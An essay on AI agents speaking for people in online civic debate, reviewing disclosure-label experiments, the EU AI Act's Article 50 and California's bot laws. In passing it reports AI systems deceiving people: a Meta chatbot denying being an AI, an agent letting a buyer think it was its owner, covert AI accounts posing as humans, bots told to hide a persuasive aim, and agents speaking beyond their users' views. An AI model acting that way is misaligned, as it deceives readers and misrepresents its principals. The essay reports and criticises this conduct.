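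Dennett's objection applies to an AI in any of these roles if it poses as a human. Sanders's criticism matters most for the facilitator, because it can decide for everyone what counts as a clear or civil contribution. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) examines one such facilitator, the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group from its members' written opinions. Enríquez and colleagues warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. A spokesperson that made the same mistake would misrepresent one person, who could object.

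The role of spokesperson also has the best support in the theory. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, allow people to take part through representatives as well as directly. Suppose a woman who cannot leave her home depends on a carer who parks on the high street. She explains her worry in Portuguese to an agent, which posts it in English on the town forum, labelled as an AI writing for her. The closure of the street will bind her, she means what the post says, and her neighbours know whom to ask about it. The argument for exclusion gives no reason to turn her agent away, and a ban on it would silence someone with more at stake than most.

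The case changes if a neighbour proposes a parking bay for carers 200 metres away and the agent accepts. She has not agreed to this, and 200 metres may be too far. The agent should have said that it would ask her. On Habermolt, an agent can easily go beyond what its user has told it. Agents can join discussions on their own schedule and write from what they remember of an earlier interview, so a user may not know about most of the discussions in which their agent has spoken. Low and colleagues found that opinions written this way were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649 respectively. In one discussion, 36 of 54 such opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer records of a user's views did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and similar opinions are not necessarily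 wrong, but the pattern suggests that the model's habits replaced some of what users thought.

Habermolt lets users edit or withdraw anything written in their name and emails them one action to review each week. This helps, but in a town forum the neighbours may have replied before the correction arrives. Most of the 746 people in Anthis and colleagues' experiment preferred to speak for themselves, though they rated being represented by an agent well above giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. If the woman could join by telephone with an interpreter, that would probably serve her better than an agent, which is most valuable if she could not otherwise take part.

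Suppose an agent's operator has told it only to join local debates it finds interesting, much as TomWikiAssist's operator did with Wikipedia articles. The agent posts that it supports the closure. This reflects no resident's wish, so anyone counting opinions should leave it out. If the agent also points out the flaw in the traffic count, it is acting as a witness, and the council should check the claim. If the claim is false, residents need someone to hold responsible. The agent cannot fill that role, but the operator can, because he chose to let the agent join the debate, even though he has no view on the high street himself.

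## Disclosure: what should be said, to whom, and what labels achieve

When an agent posts for a resident who cannot leave her home, her neighbours can learn from a label such as "AI, writing for a resident" both what composed the words and whose wishes they express. Proposals for disclosure often treat the two as one. A principal could disclose at least five things, which readers can use for different purposes. Revealing some of them also burdens the principal much more than revealing others.

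### Five facts and what readers can do with them

1. The account is an AI's. A reader who knows this will not count its post as a resident's wish, or believe that a car nearly hit it outside the bakery. She can also decide whether to spend her evening arguing with something that never tires and has no vote.

2. An AI wrote this text. The account may still belong to a person. Readers can check the figures and quotations more carefully, and stop taking fluent prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject. They do not learn whether the person agrees with every sentence.

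3. The principal is a certain person or organisation. Readers can look for an interest, such as a car park operator's, and they know whom to question or complain to.

4. The AI has certain instructions. Two agents may post the same accurate traffic figures, one told to answer questions and the other told to win support for closing the high street. Anyone reading the campaigning agent should ask which figures it left out.

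5. The principal runs a certain number of accounts. If twelve accounts agree and one firm runs them all, readers can treat them as one opinion. Labelling all twelve as AI would not reveal this.

People often start reading a thread midway, so every post by an agent needs its own label. If a person and an agent share an account, labeling only the account would mislead readers, because the label would also cover the posts the person typed.

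Naming whoever an AI agent acts for is the disclosure most likely to harm people. A shop assistant may support closing the high street while her employer campaigns against it, and a tenant may want to criticise his landlord. Many forums let such people write under pseudonyms, and their reasons for doing so still apply when they use an agent. The need for anonymity is a much weaker objection to labelling an account as AI or disclosing how many accounts its operator runs, because "AI, one of three accounts run by the same person" does not identify anyone.

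The name also need not be public. A forum could show readers only the interest behind an agent, such as "a resident" or "a retailer on the street", and have its moderators keep the name in case the agent defames somebody. The shop assistant would then depend on volunteers to keep her details private, and they might lose them in a hack or have to hand them to a court. It seems fairest to ask a private person who runs one agent for no more identification than someone who writes their own posts. Readers have more reason to want the name of a company or a campaign, which also has less to fear from publicity.

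### Three arguments for disclosure

The most familiar argument for disclosure is that readers can weigh a contribution better if they know its source. This is true only if the source matters, readers don't already know it, and they adjust sensibly once they learn it.

The source matters mainly for testimony and statements of preference, which readers cannot check. Whether readers already know that the source is an AI depends on the setting. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that 98–99% of people who had chatted with a campaign's bot knew it was an AI, with or without a label. The Zurich AI accounts on r/changemyview, by contrast, posed as people with jobs and families.

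The most doubtful premise is that readers adjust sensibly to a label. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that readers distrusted labelled headlines, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed that an AI had done all the work. The Debrief reported on an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false posts about science more credible and accurate ones less so. That is the opposite of what a label is meant to do, although it is a single experiment.

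Another argument for disclosure, which doesn't depend on how readers use the information, is that an AI passing as a person wrongs the people it deceives, even if everything else it tells them is true and they lose nothing. Failing to disclose deceives readers only if they would otherwise assume that a person is writing. They make no strong assumption about an unsigned leaflet, but they do about an account that has a first name, answers questions and writes "I". A person using a pseudonym doesn't deceive readers in this way, because they can correctly assume that "Baker42" is a person without knowing which one.

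Not everyone accepts the moral premise that deception can be wrong without doing harm. The best reason for it is that people choose where to give their time, sympathy and candour. A reader who consoles an invented abuse survivor has given sympathy she would have withheld if she had known, even if she never finds out. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing in online mental health support, one participant called an AI-written comment addressed to them "a violation of trust". Another thought that a person in crisis who found out might feel worse than if nobody had replied. An argument about bus timetables is less intimate, and a resident who unknowingly has one with an agent loses little. But labelling the agent takes the principal very little effort, so he needs some reason for denying her the choice, and wanting her to believe he is a neighbour is a poor reason.

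An AI label may not be enough to address complaints about deception. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose. The chatbot in their experiment had instructions to persuade people and not to tell them so. An "AI-generated" label would be accurate but would not disclose that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

The remaining argument is Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money, that undisclosed AI makes everyone else on the forum less trusted, while its principal bears little of the loss. There is some evidence that human writers are trusted less when readers suspect AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to an AI lowered trust in it only if participants believed they were seeing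 a mixture of human and AI profiles, as they would on a forum with some AI participants. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or an AI image. Many thought the real photograph was fake. Demand for the outlet was about 10 percentage points lower among participants who believed the image was AI, and they rated the outlet's quality lower, even when the photograph was real. People who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to suspect its pictures, so the suspicion may not have caused the whole difference.

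Labels protect trust only if most AI participants carry them. If only honest principals comply, readers who have learned to look for labels may assume that every unlabeled post comes from a person, which helps covert AI accounts. Compliance is also hard to count on, and *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists considerations that can discourage disclosure, including a low chance that readers will notice, stigma, and knowing that others don't disclose.

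### People who need help with writing

Disclosing AI help reduces trust in the writer. In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. The effect held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and milder wording, such as a statement that the AI had only proofread, did not remove it. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use, which gives writers a reason to disclose if they expect to get caught.

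*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* attributes the loss of trust after disclosure to doubts about legitimacy, because people assume that a human does certain kinds of work. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that readers treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers judged writers more harshly as the disclosed share of AI text rose, and some called them lazy. Much of this evidence concerns workplaces or imagined scenarios, so the effect of disclosure on a town forum could be larger or smaller.

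A compulsory label on all AI-assisted writing would most burden people who cannot easily write without the help. Under a narrower rule, a post would count as a person's own if they had read it and were willing to defend it.

Suppose a woman writes a post in Portuguese and an AI translates it into English. The AI chose every English word, but the opinion is hers, and she will defend the original. A note that an AI translated the post, with the Portuguese attached, lets bilingual neighbours check the translation and keeps others from holding a clumsy phrase against her. The label "AI-generated" would serve her badly, since Altay and Gilardi's readers took it to mean full automation. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) notes that a disclosure can instead distinguish AI-generated text from AI-edited text and name the steps in which the AI took part. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that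 even a precise note would make readers trust her somewhat less. The forum should probably recommend the note without requiring it, and add it automatically if the forum's own tool did the translating.

A dyslexic man dictates what he thinks about the road closure and has an AI turn it into four paragraphs. He listens to the draft, removes a near miss with a car that the AI invented, and posts the rest. His neighbours would learn from a label that the polish is not his own, which has no bearing on traffic. He would lose trust, or have to explain a disability to strangers to regain it. The rule should not require a label in this case, although he should not lie if somebody asks. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI drafts can distort how readers perceive a writer's opinions, but his best protection against that is to check the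 draft as he did.

In the third case, by contrast, a campaigner's agent drafts forty replies, and he approves them all within a minute, under his own name. He will have to answer for the posts, but his name leads readers to think he has considered their arguments, which he has not seen. These posts are the agent's and need an AI label next to his name. Other users cannot tell whether he read the posts, but he knows, and the platform can see how quickly he approved them. If readers trust labelled posts less, he also has an incentive to start reading, because he could then drop the label.

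### Whether labels weaken persuasion

Many people hope that a label will not only inform readers but also make them harder to persuade. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this on written arguments in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026, first released in 2025). In July 2024 they recruited Americans online and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of four claims, such as that colleges should pay athletes salaries. They then read a message of roughly 100 words supporting the claim and rated their agreement again. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors.

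Everyone assigned to a claim read the same text. Only the stated author varied, at random:

| Stated author | Share who believed it | Average rise in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI model | 94.6% | 9.44 points |
| A human policy expert | 89.3% | 10.73 points |
| None | not applicable | 9.35 points |

Across all groups, the messages moved opinion by 9.74 points. After adjusting for the topic and for initial opinions, Gallegos and colleagues estimated that messages with an AI label moved opinion 0.11 points more than messages with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The AI label could therefore have removed at most nearly a fifth of the effect, and it could also have added to it. Messages with the AI label moved opinion 1.04 points less than messages with the human label, with an interval from −2.89 to 0.80. Neither difference was statistically significant,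 and labels did not significantly change how accurate people found the message or how willing they were to share it.

Disbelief does not explain the result, since 92.0% of those who saw either label believed it. Excluding participants who did not believe the label widened the gap between the AI and human labels to 1.82 points, with an interval that only just included zero. Older participants responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The wording may also have mattered, because "expert AI model" suggests an authority that a plain badge would not. The researchers chose subjects on which few people have firm views, so that the messages had a chance of working.

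A label can lower readers' opinion of a text without changing what they conclude from it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A closing line attributing the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale and interest in the policy by 3.2%, but did not detectably change support for the policy. The loss of perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may fade as people become familiar with AI-generated text.

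Gallegos and colleagues think the AI label should be compared with no label, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. This is less clear on a forum. In their unlabelled group, only 39% thought a person had written the message, and 31% thought an AI had. If a forum account looks like a neighbour's, many more readers will presumably assume that a person is writing, and the AI label should then be compared with the human label.

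Two similar experiments disagree about whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told it is an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly founded belief. It was equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an "expert", although only 45% of the expert group clearly described it as human afterwards. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tried harder to deceive participants, giving the supposed human a back story, slow replies and occasional spelling mistakes. Their 554 participants, who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19, lost about 13 points of confidence in the theory after talking to the "human" and about 7 after talking to the labelled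 AI, a difference of 5.88 points (interval 2.58 to 9.17).

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade in general, so the true gap could be smaller. Even so, their result is a reason to be cautious about applying the Gallegos finding to an AI that poses convincingly as a person. Such an AI may get part of its influence from being mistaken for a human, and a label would remove that part.

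Telling people what an AI is trying to do has a much clearer effect than labelling it as AI. In July 2026, the week before the European Union's labelling duty for chatbots took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. They chose issues on which AI had proved persuasive before. Without a label, opinion moved 12.6 points. With the EU's official AI badge and a permanent banner, it moved 13.1 points, and their test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. A third group also saw the bot's instructions, including its order to hide its purpose, and moved only 6.3 points. This group judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

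Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine, so the badge added little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore do not extend their result to social media feeds, where readers may not know that a machine wrote a post. They also could not separate the effect of learning the bot's aim from the effect of learning that it had been instructed to hide that aim.

Readers may not need to know an AI participant's exact instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people before a chat that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade and to select which facts they present. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the bot would take produced no detectable further reduction, though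 the experiment that tested this was imprecise. A forum could post a general warning without relying on principals to report their instructions honestly. But the warning may also weaken the effect of sound arguments, since Orchinik and Rand leave open whether it makes people more discerning or only more sceptical.

Warning people about an AI does not always reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Explicit warnings about the flattery made them think less of the chatbot but hardly reduced its influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that disclosure in the style of online shops lowered a sales chatbot's success rate by 5.7 percentage points, to 55.5%, but the drop could have been chance. Shoppers and people seeking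 advice may be less wary than people who know they are discussing politics.

Less research bears on naming the principal. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade if they think a model is politically biased, so learning that a party runs the agent might have a similar effect. Being named might also hurt the party. According to *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain who learn that a campaign uses AI to contact voters consider its outreach less legitimate. However, that study measured reactions to anticipated outreach. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where people had a real conversation, the AI badge alone did not harm the campaign in this way.

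### How readers take posts without a label

Readers also draw conclusions from a missing label. In fact-checking research, marking some false headlines made unmarked ones more believable, which researchers call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

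Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels have the same effect, raising belief in images without labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with AI images, and labelled three of the six AI images. A label lowered belief that the pictured event had happened, by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the rise for real photographs was statistically significant. If that pattern is real, the added belief was mostly warranted, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

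*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI images made participants more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made pictures, and more doubtful of true claims paired with labelled ones. Participants seem to have thought the label was about whether the claim was true, although it described only the picture.

These experiments used images, and text may behave differently. A photograph supports a claim by showing that something happened, so learning that an AI made it removes the evidence. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI images lowered belief in what they appeared to show by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. An argument about traffic counts has the same merit whether or not an AI wrote it. A post that begins "I was nearly run over last week" is more like a photograph. An unlabelled AI would probably gain most from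 posts like this, because readers trust people to be honest about their own experiences.

The gain per post looks small, but a principal with many covert accounts gets it on every post. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest labelling human-made content as well, because "verified" marks on true headlines removed the implied truth effect in the earlier fact-checking research. To do this, a forum would need a way to confirm that a person wrote a post. Without labels on human posts, the benefit of labelling AI posts depends on how many undisclosed AI accounts moderators can find.

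### The argument that survives

If labels inform readers without weakening persuasion, the argument from deception is unaffected, because it does not depend on readers resisting. A resident who knows that an agent is arguing for the closure, and comes to agree with it, has made up her own mind. The Gallegos result also removes an excuse for not labelling, since a principal with a good written case apparently loses little by doing so. He may lose more if readers would otherwise have taken the agent for a person, as in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, but he had no right to influence that he could get only by deceiving them.

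The argument that readers can weigh the source holds only in a narrower form. An AI label helps readers discount invented experience and avoid counting an agent as a resident. A warning about the agent's purpose protects them better against one-sided persuasion, and they need to know how many accounts one principal runs to spot false consensus. The argument from trust is the most vulnerable because it depends on how many principals comply.

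Preventing deception is a reason to label AI posts only while readers assume that a person is writing. If they stop assuming this, unlabelled posts will mislead fewer of them, and the case for labels will depend more on restoring trust. An agent that claims to have had a childhood or a commute would still be lying. Preventing deception also doesn't justify labelling the dyslexic man's post, because his neighbours correctly believe that he means what it says.

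## What the law requires AI accounts to disclose

A law can require labels everywhere, not only on one forum's pages. The European Union has required AI systems that talk to people to identify themselves since 2 August 2026. California has had a law on bots since 2019, but it applies to far fewer accounts. The two laws differ on who must disclose, to whom and for what purpose.

### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

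The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places disclosure duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a retailers' association subscribes to an OpenAI agent and has it argue against closing the high street to cars, OpenAI is the provider and the association is the deployer.

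Three duties in the European Commission's *Article 50*, an online copy of the law as amended to July 2026, matter for discussion accounts:

- Article 50(1): providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Article 50(2): providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.
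- Article 50(4): deployers must disclose that an AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not do so if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Providers of systems that were already on the market on 2 August had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcing. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office is responsible only for certain systems, such as those whose provider also made the underlying model.

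The article is short, and much of its practical meaning comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The publication page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), offered 23 language versions when it was last updated on 5 November, which suggests that the Commission had formally adopted them by then. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

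### Bots and agents that talk to people

Article 50(1) applies to AI systems intended to interact directly with natural persons. The European Commission lists bots on social networks among its examples of such systems. A single reply counts as an interaction, and a person need not start it, since content that draws a human response can also count. The rule therefore covers a bot that opens a thread about a zoning plan and answers the people who comment.

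The Commission wants AI agents to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, though Article 50(1) mentions only the first. It justifies the second by the need to know who has delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. A company could argue in court that the law does not require the second disclosure. The guidelines' passage on agents also makes no allowance for principals with good reasons to stay pseudonymous, such as a shop assistant whose employer is campaigning on the other side. A label reading "AI, writing for a resident" would satisfy the article, but perhaps not the guidelines.

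Providers often cannot know where their customers will use an agent. In that case, the Commission expects them to build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. Meta's Muse agent, which let a buyer think he was talking to its owner, would not have met this standard in the EU.

The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It applies only if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would recognise the AI, and the Commission limits it to situations with "almost no doubt left". Examples the Commission accepts are a coding assistant available only to professional developers and the computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. The provider also has to consider children, older people and others who might find the AI harder to spot. An AI account on an open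 town forum would hardly ever qualify, even if half the residents suspected it was an AI.

Providers can choose how to disclose, but a notice buried in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange with each person is usually sufficient. The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused about it.

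Article 50(1) does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the AI's text and sends it as the one conducting the conversation. It is not enough that a person could have stepped in. The article therefore does not cover an AI draft that a dyslexic man checks before posting, but it probably does cover forty replies that a campaigner approves within a minute. The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the company that supplied the software, which may not know how carefully a user reviews the text. Any duty on the user has to come from Article 50(4).

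### Texts on matters of public interest

The Commission defines the terms of Article 50(4) broadly enough to include comment threads as well as more obvious targets, such as newspapers and corporate websites. A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, which excludes a small private chat group. It informs the public if it is meant to communicate "knowledge, opinions or facts", so advocacy counts as well as reporting. Matters of public interest can be local, as in one of the Commission's examples, an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. A lobby group's AI-generated comment on a zoning plan would normally need a label unless, like "Agreed!", it is so short that it conveys almost nothing.

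The group can avoid the label only if it meets two conditions. First, the text must go through human review or editorial control. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement examines the substance and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Correcting the grammar or quickly approving the text does not count, and the exemption lapses if an AI changes the substance after the reviewer has signed off. Second, a person or organisation must hold ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, and the Commission wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find.

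This trade-off is sensible. Readers of an unlabelled comment don't learn everything about how the campaign produced it, but they can hold someone responsible for it. The campaigner who approves forty replies in a minute doesn't meet the first condition, so if he works for an organisation, it has to label those replies.

### Private users and researchers

Private individuals have no duties as deployers when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission applies this even to someone who makes deepfakes, realistic AI-generated images or recordings, and spreads them on social media. A resident can therefore post an unedited AI draft in the town forum without a label, but a consultancy that posts the same text must label it. The exemption spares people who need help with writing from a duty that would make others trust them less. It also means that a resident who secretly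 runs twenty accounts for his own cause has no labelling duty under Article 50(4).

An activity is professional if a person regularly earns money from it or carries it out as part of a business, trade or occupation. Someone who acts for a professional organisation, even as an outside contractor, is covered by that organisation's duties. Unpaid activists are harder to classify. A volunteer who runs an agent on a campaign's instructions is probably covered by the campaign's duty, while one who acts alone is probably exempt.

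The exemption does not apply to providers. The company that provides a resident's agent must still design it to identify itself, even if the software is free or open source. A hobbyist who builds his own bot could also be a provider, because the definition includes individuals. But the Commission's examples of systems built for in-house use involve organisations, so it is unclear how an authority would treat him.

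The Act does not apply to AI systems specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, who need not reveal which is which. The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview was close to this example. A similar experiment in the EU today might be exempt from Article 50 altogether, though a regulator could object that the researchers used commercial models that were not developed for research. Data protection law and research ethics standards would still apply.

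A separate exclusion for testing products before they go on sale does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company that tried out a commercial persuasion bot on a live forum could not use this exclusion to avoid disclosure.

### What the EU owes bystanders

Article 50(1) does not protect a resident who reads a bot's comments in a thread on the zoning plan but never replies. The Commission reads that paragraph as covering only people who interact directly with the system. It places people who are merely exposed to the system's output under Articles 50(2) and 50(4).

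The disclosure a reader is entitled to depends on who runs the bot. If a lobby group runs it, Article 50(4) entitles her to a visible label when she first sees each comment, unless the group has met the conditions for human review and editorial responsibility. If a private person runs it, she is entitled only to a machine-readable mark, which helps her only if she suspects the comment and checks it with a detection tool. For this purpose, the Commission defines her "first exposure" as the moment when she wants to verify the content and consults the tool.

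A bystander who reads a bot's posts without replying may still benefit from a label intended for someone else. The bot has to inform each person that it is an AI no later than their first interaction, and any reader might reply at any time, so the safest design is a visible label on every post. But a provider could instead have the bot disclose this only in its first answer to each person, and a bystander who arrives at the fifth answer would then see no notice. The law would protect bystanders better if Article 50(1) applied to everyone who can read what the bot writes.

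The forum does not have to fill this gap, because a site that only hosts other people's posts is not a deployer. The Commission still encourages such sites to preserve labels and help readers detect AI content. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce risks, but that item does not mention text.

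### California's bot law

California legislators passed SB 1001 in 2018, and it took effect on July 1, 2019. As CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) sets out in its copy of the statute, a violation has five elements:

1. The account is a bot, meaning an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
2. Someone uses it to communicate or interact online with a person in California.
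3. They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
4. They do so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
5. Their aim is to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction, or to influence a vote in an election.

A clear and conspicuous disclosure that the account is a bot removes the liability. The user does not have to name the principal.

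The law applies on small sites as well as large platforms. It defines "online" as any public-facing website or application, which would include a town forum with 300 members. The figure of 10 million monthly US visitors appears only in the definition of "online platform", a term the statute uses to exempt service providers such as web hosts from any duty.

Suppose a bot posing as a local shopkeeper tells Californians lies about a zoning plan that the city council will decide. This can satisfy the first four elements but not the fifth, because nobody is buying or selling anything and a council vote is not an election, so the bot's principal would not break this law. If the plan went to a local ballot, the fifth element would be satisfied, but the fourth might not be. A bot that posted only accurate traffic figures would deceive voters about who was speaking, but arguably not about the content.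 An invented story about the shopkeeper's lost customers would be a clearer violation.

The first element also excludes many of the agents people now use. If an owner writes a third of the posts on an account and her agent writes the rest, it is hard to argue that substantially all of them come from a machine. The EU duty does not depend on how much of an account is automated. California's statute also has no enforcement clause, so anyone bringing a case would have to rely on another law, such as the state's general ban on unfair business practices.

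### AB 410 and what passed instead

In February 2025, Assembly Member Wilson introduced AB 410, which would have removed the requirements of deceptive intent and of a sale or election. Under the last version in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it did three things:

- disclose that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person;
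- answer truthfully if asked whether it was a bot or a human;
- refrain from trying to mislead anyone about this.

The second duty addressed a real problem. According to a Senate committee analysis reproduced by CalMatters, the magazine *WIRED* tested Meta chatbots that displayed an AI notice on screen. One, a character based on a famous chef, denied being an AI when asked and described itself as "the real deal".

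The bill defined a bot as an account or application that a reasonable person could take for a human and whose output came substantially from generative AI. Public prosecutors could have sought a court order or a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The hidden zoning bot would have been illegal. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), Wilson had agreed to limit the bill to bots that operate autonomously, so it would not have covered a person who reviewed AI drafts before posting them.

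The bill might also have protected bystanders more than Article 50(1) does. An early version required disclosure to anyone a bot "interacts" with, and an amendment in April 2025 changed this to anyone it "communicates" with. A public comment arguably communicates with everyone who reads it, though the bill did not settle this.

AB 410 passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025. Microsoft supported it, and Oakland Privacy, the only group listed as opposed, dropped its opposition at the first hearing. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back on August 29. Committee staff had warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts, though it is unclear whether that was the reason. The bill made no further progress before the two-year session ended, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports. Legislators would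 have to introduce a new bill to revive it.

California has instead regulated particular kinds of chatbot. One law, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) notes that people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Another law, which the governor signed on September 28, 2026, bars large private businesses from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). Neither law covers an account that argues with strangers about zoning, so the gap in the 2019 law remains.

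### Disclosure laws elsewhere

China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, require users who publish AI-generated content to declare it and apply the platform's label. Platforms must look for hidden marks in a file's metadata and add their own visible notices. The rules cover private residents, whom the EU exempts, and let bystanders see a label without having to interact with anyone. They also make platforms check what every user posts.

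South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, is closer to the EU's rules for providers. Businesses that offer generative AI must notify their users and label the output, but people who only use the AI have no such duty. In the United States, Utah's and Maine's chatbot disclosure laws cover dealings between businesses and consumers, so they would not apply to the zoning bot either.

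### Free speech and anonymous bots

An American legislature that wanted to copy the EU's rules would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The leading case on anonymity is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers." The state fined her $100 under a law that required a name on campaign literature. The Supreme Court ruled in her favor, holding that authors may omit their names just as they may omit any other content, and that anonymity protects people with unpopular views from retaliation.

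The decision poses a direct problem for any rule that requires a private person's AI agent to disclose her name. If McIntyre could distribute an unsigned leaflet, it is hard to see why she should have to sign one that her agent posts. A label that says only "AI" is easier to defend because it doesn't identify anyone.

However, enforcing even that label might identify people. The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo pointed out in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that someone wrongly accused of being a bot may have to reveal who they are to prove they are human. They also argued that broad disclosure laws are poorly matched to the harms legislators cite, and that bots are a new medium that people use for satire and criticism as well as manipulation.

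The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar objection to AB 410. It argued that a rule covering all bots, rather than only deceptive or malicious ones, serves no significant government interest and is unconstitutional. Some chatbots only deliver answers a person wrote in advance, and people write the code for even the sophisticated ones.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that generative AI has weakened this link between the programmer and the words. Nobody decides in advance what a language model will write. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate content, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that technology may "attenuate the connection" between what an AI does and a human's right to speak. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that an AI has rights of its own but accepts that restricting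 its speech can violate people's rights.

This reply works best for an agent like TomWikiAssist, which picked its own subjects, and much less well for the woman whose agent translates and posts her worry about parking. The committee itself quotes Eugene Volokh and other legal scholars, who think that AI output may well be a conduit for people's ideas if those people have carefully shaped it to express their views. The agents that speak most faithfully for the people they represent therefore have the strongest claim to constitutional protection, and a court would have to decide case by case how much a person had contributed.

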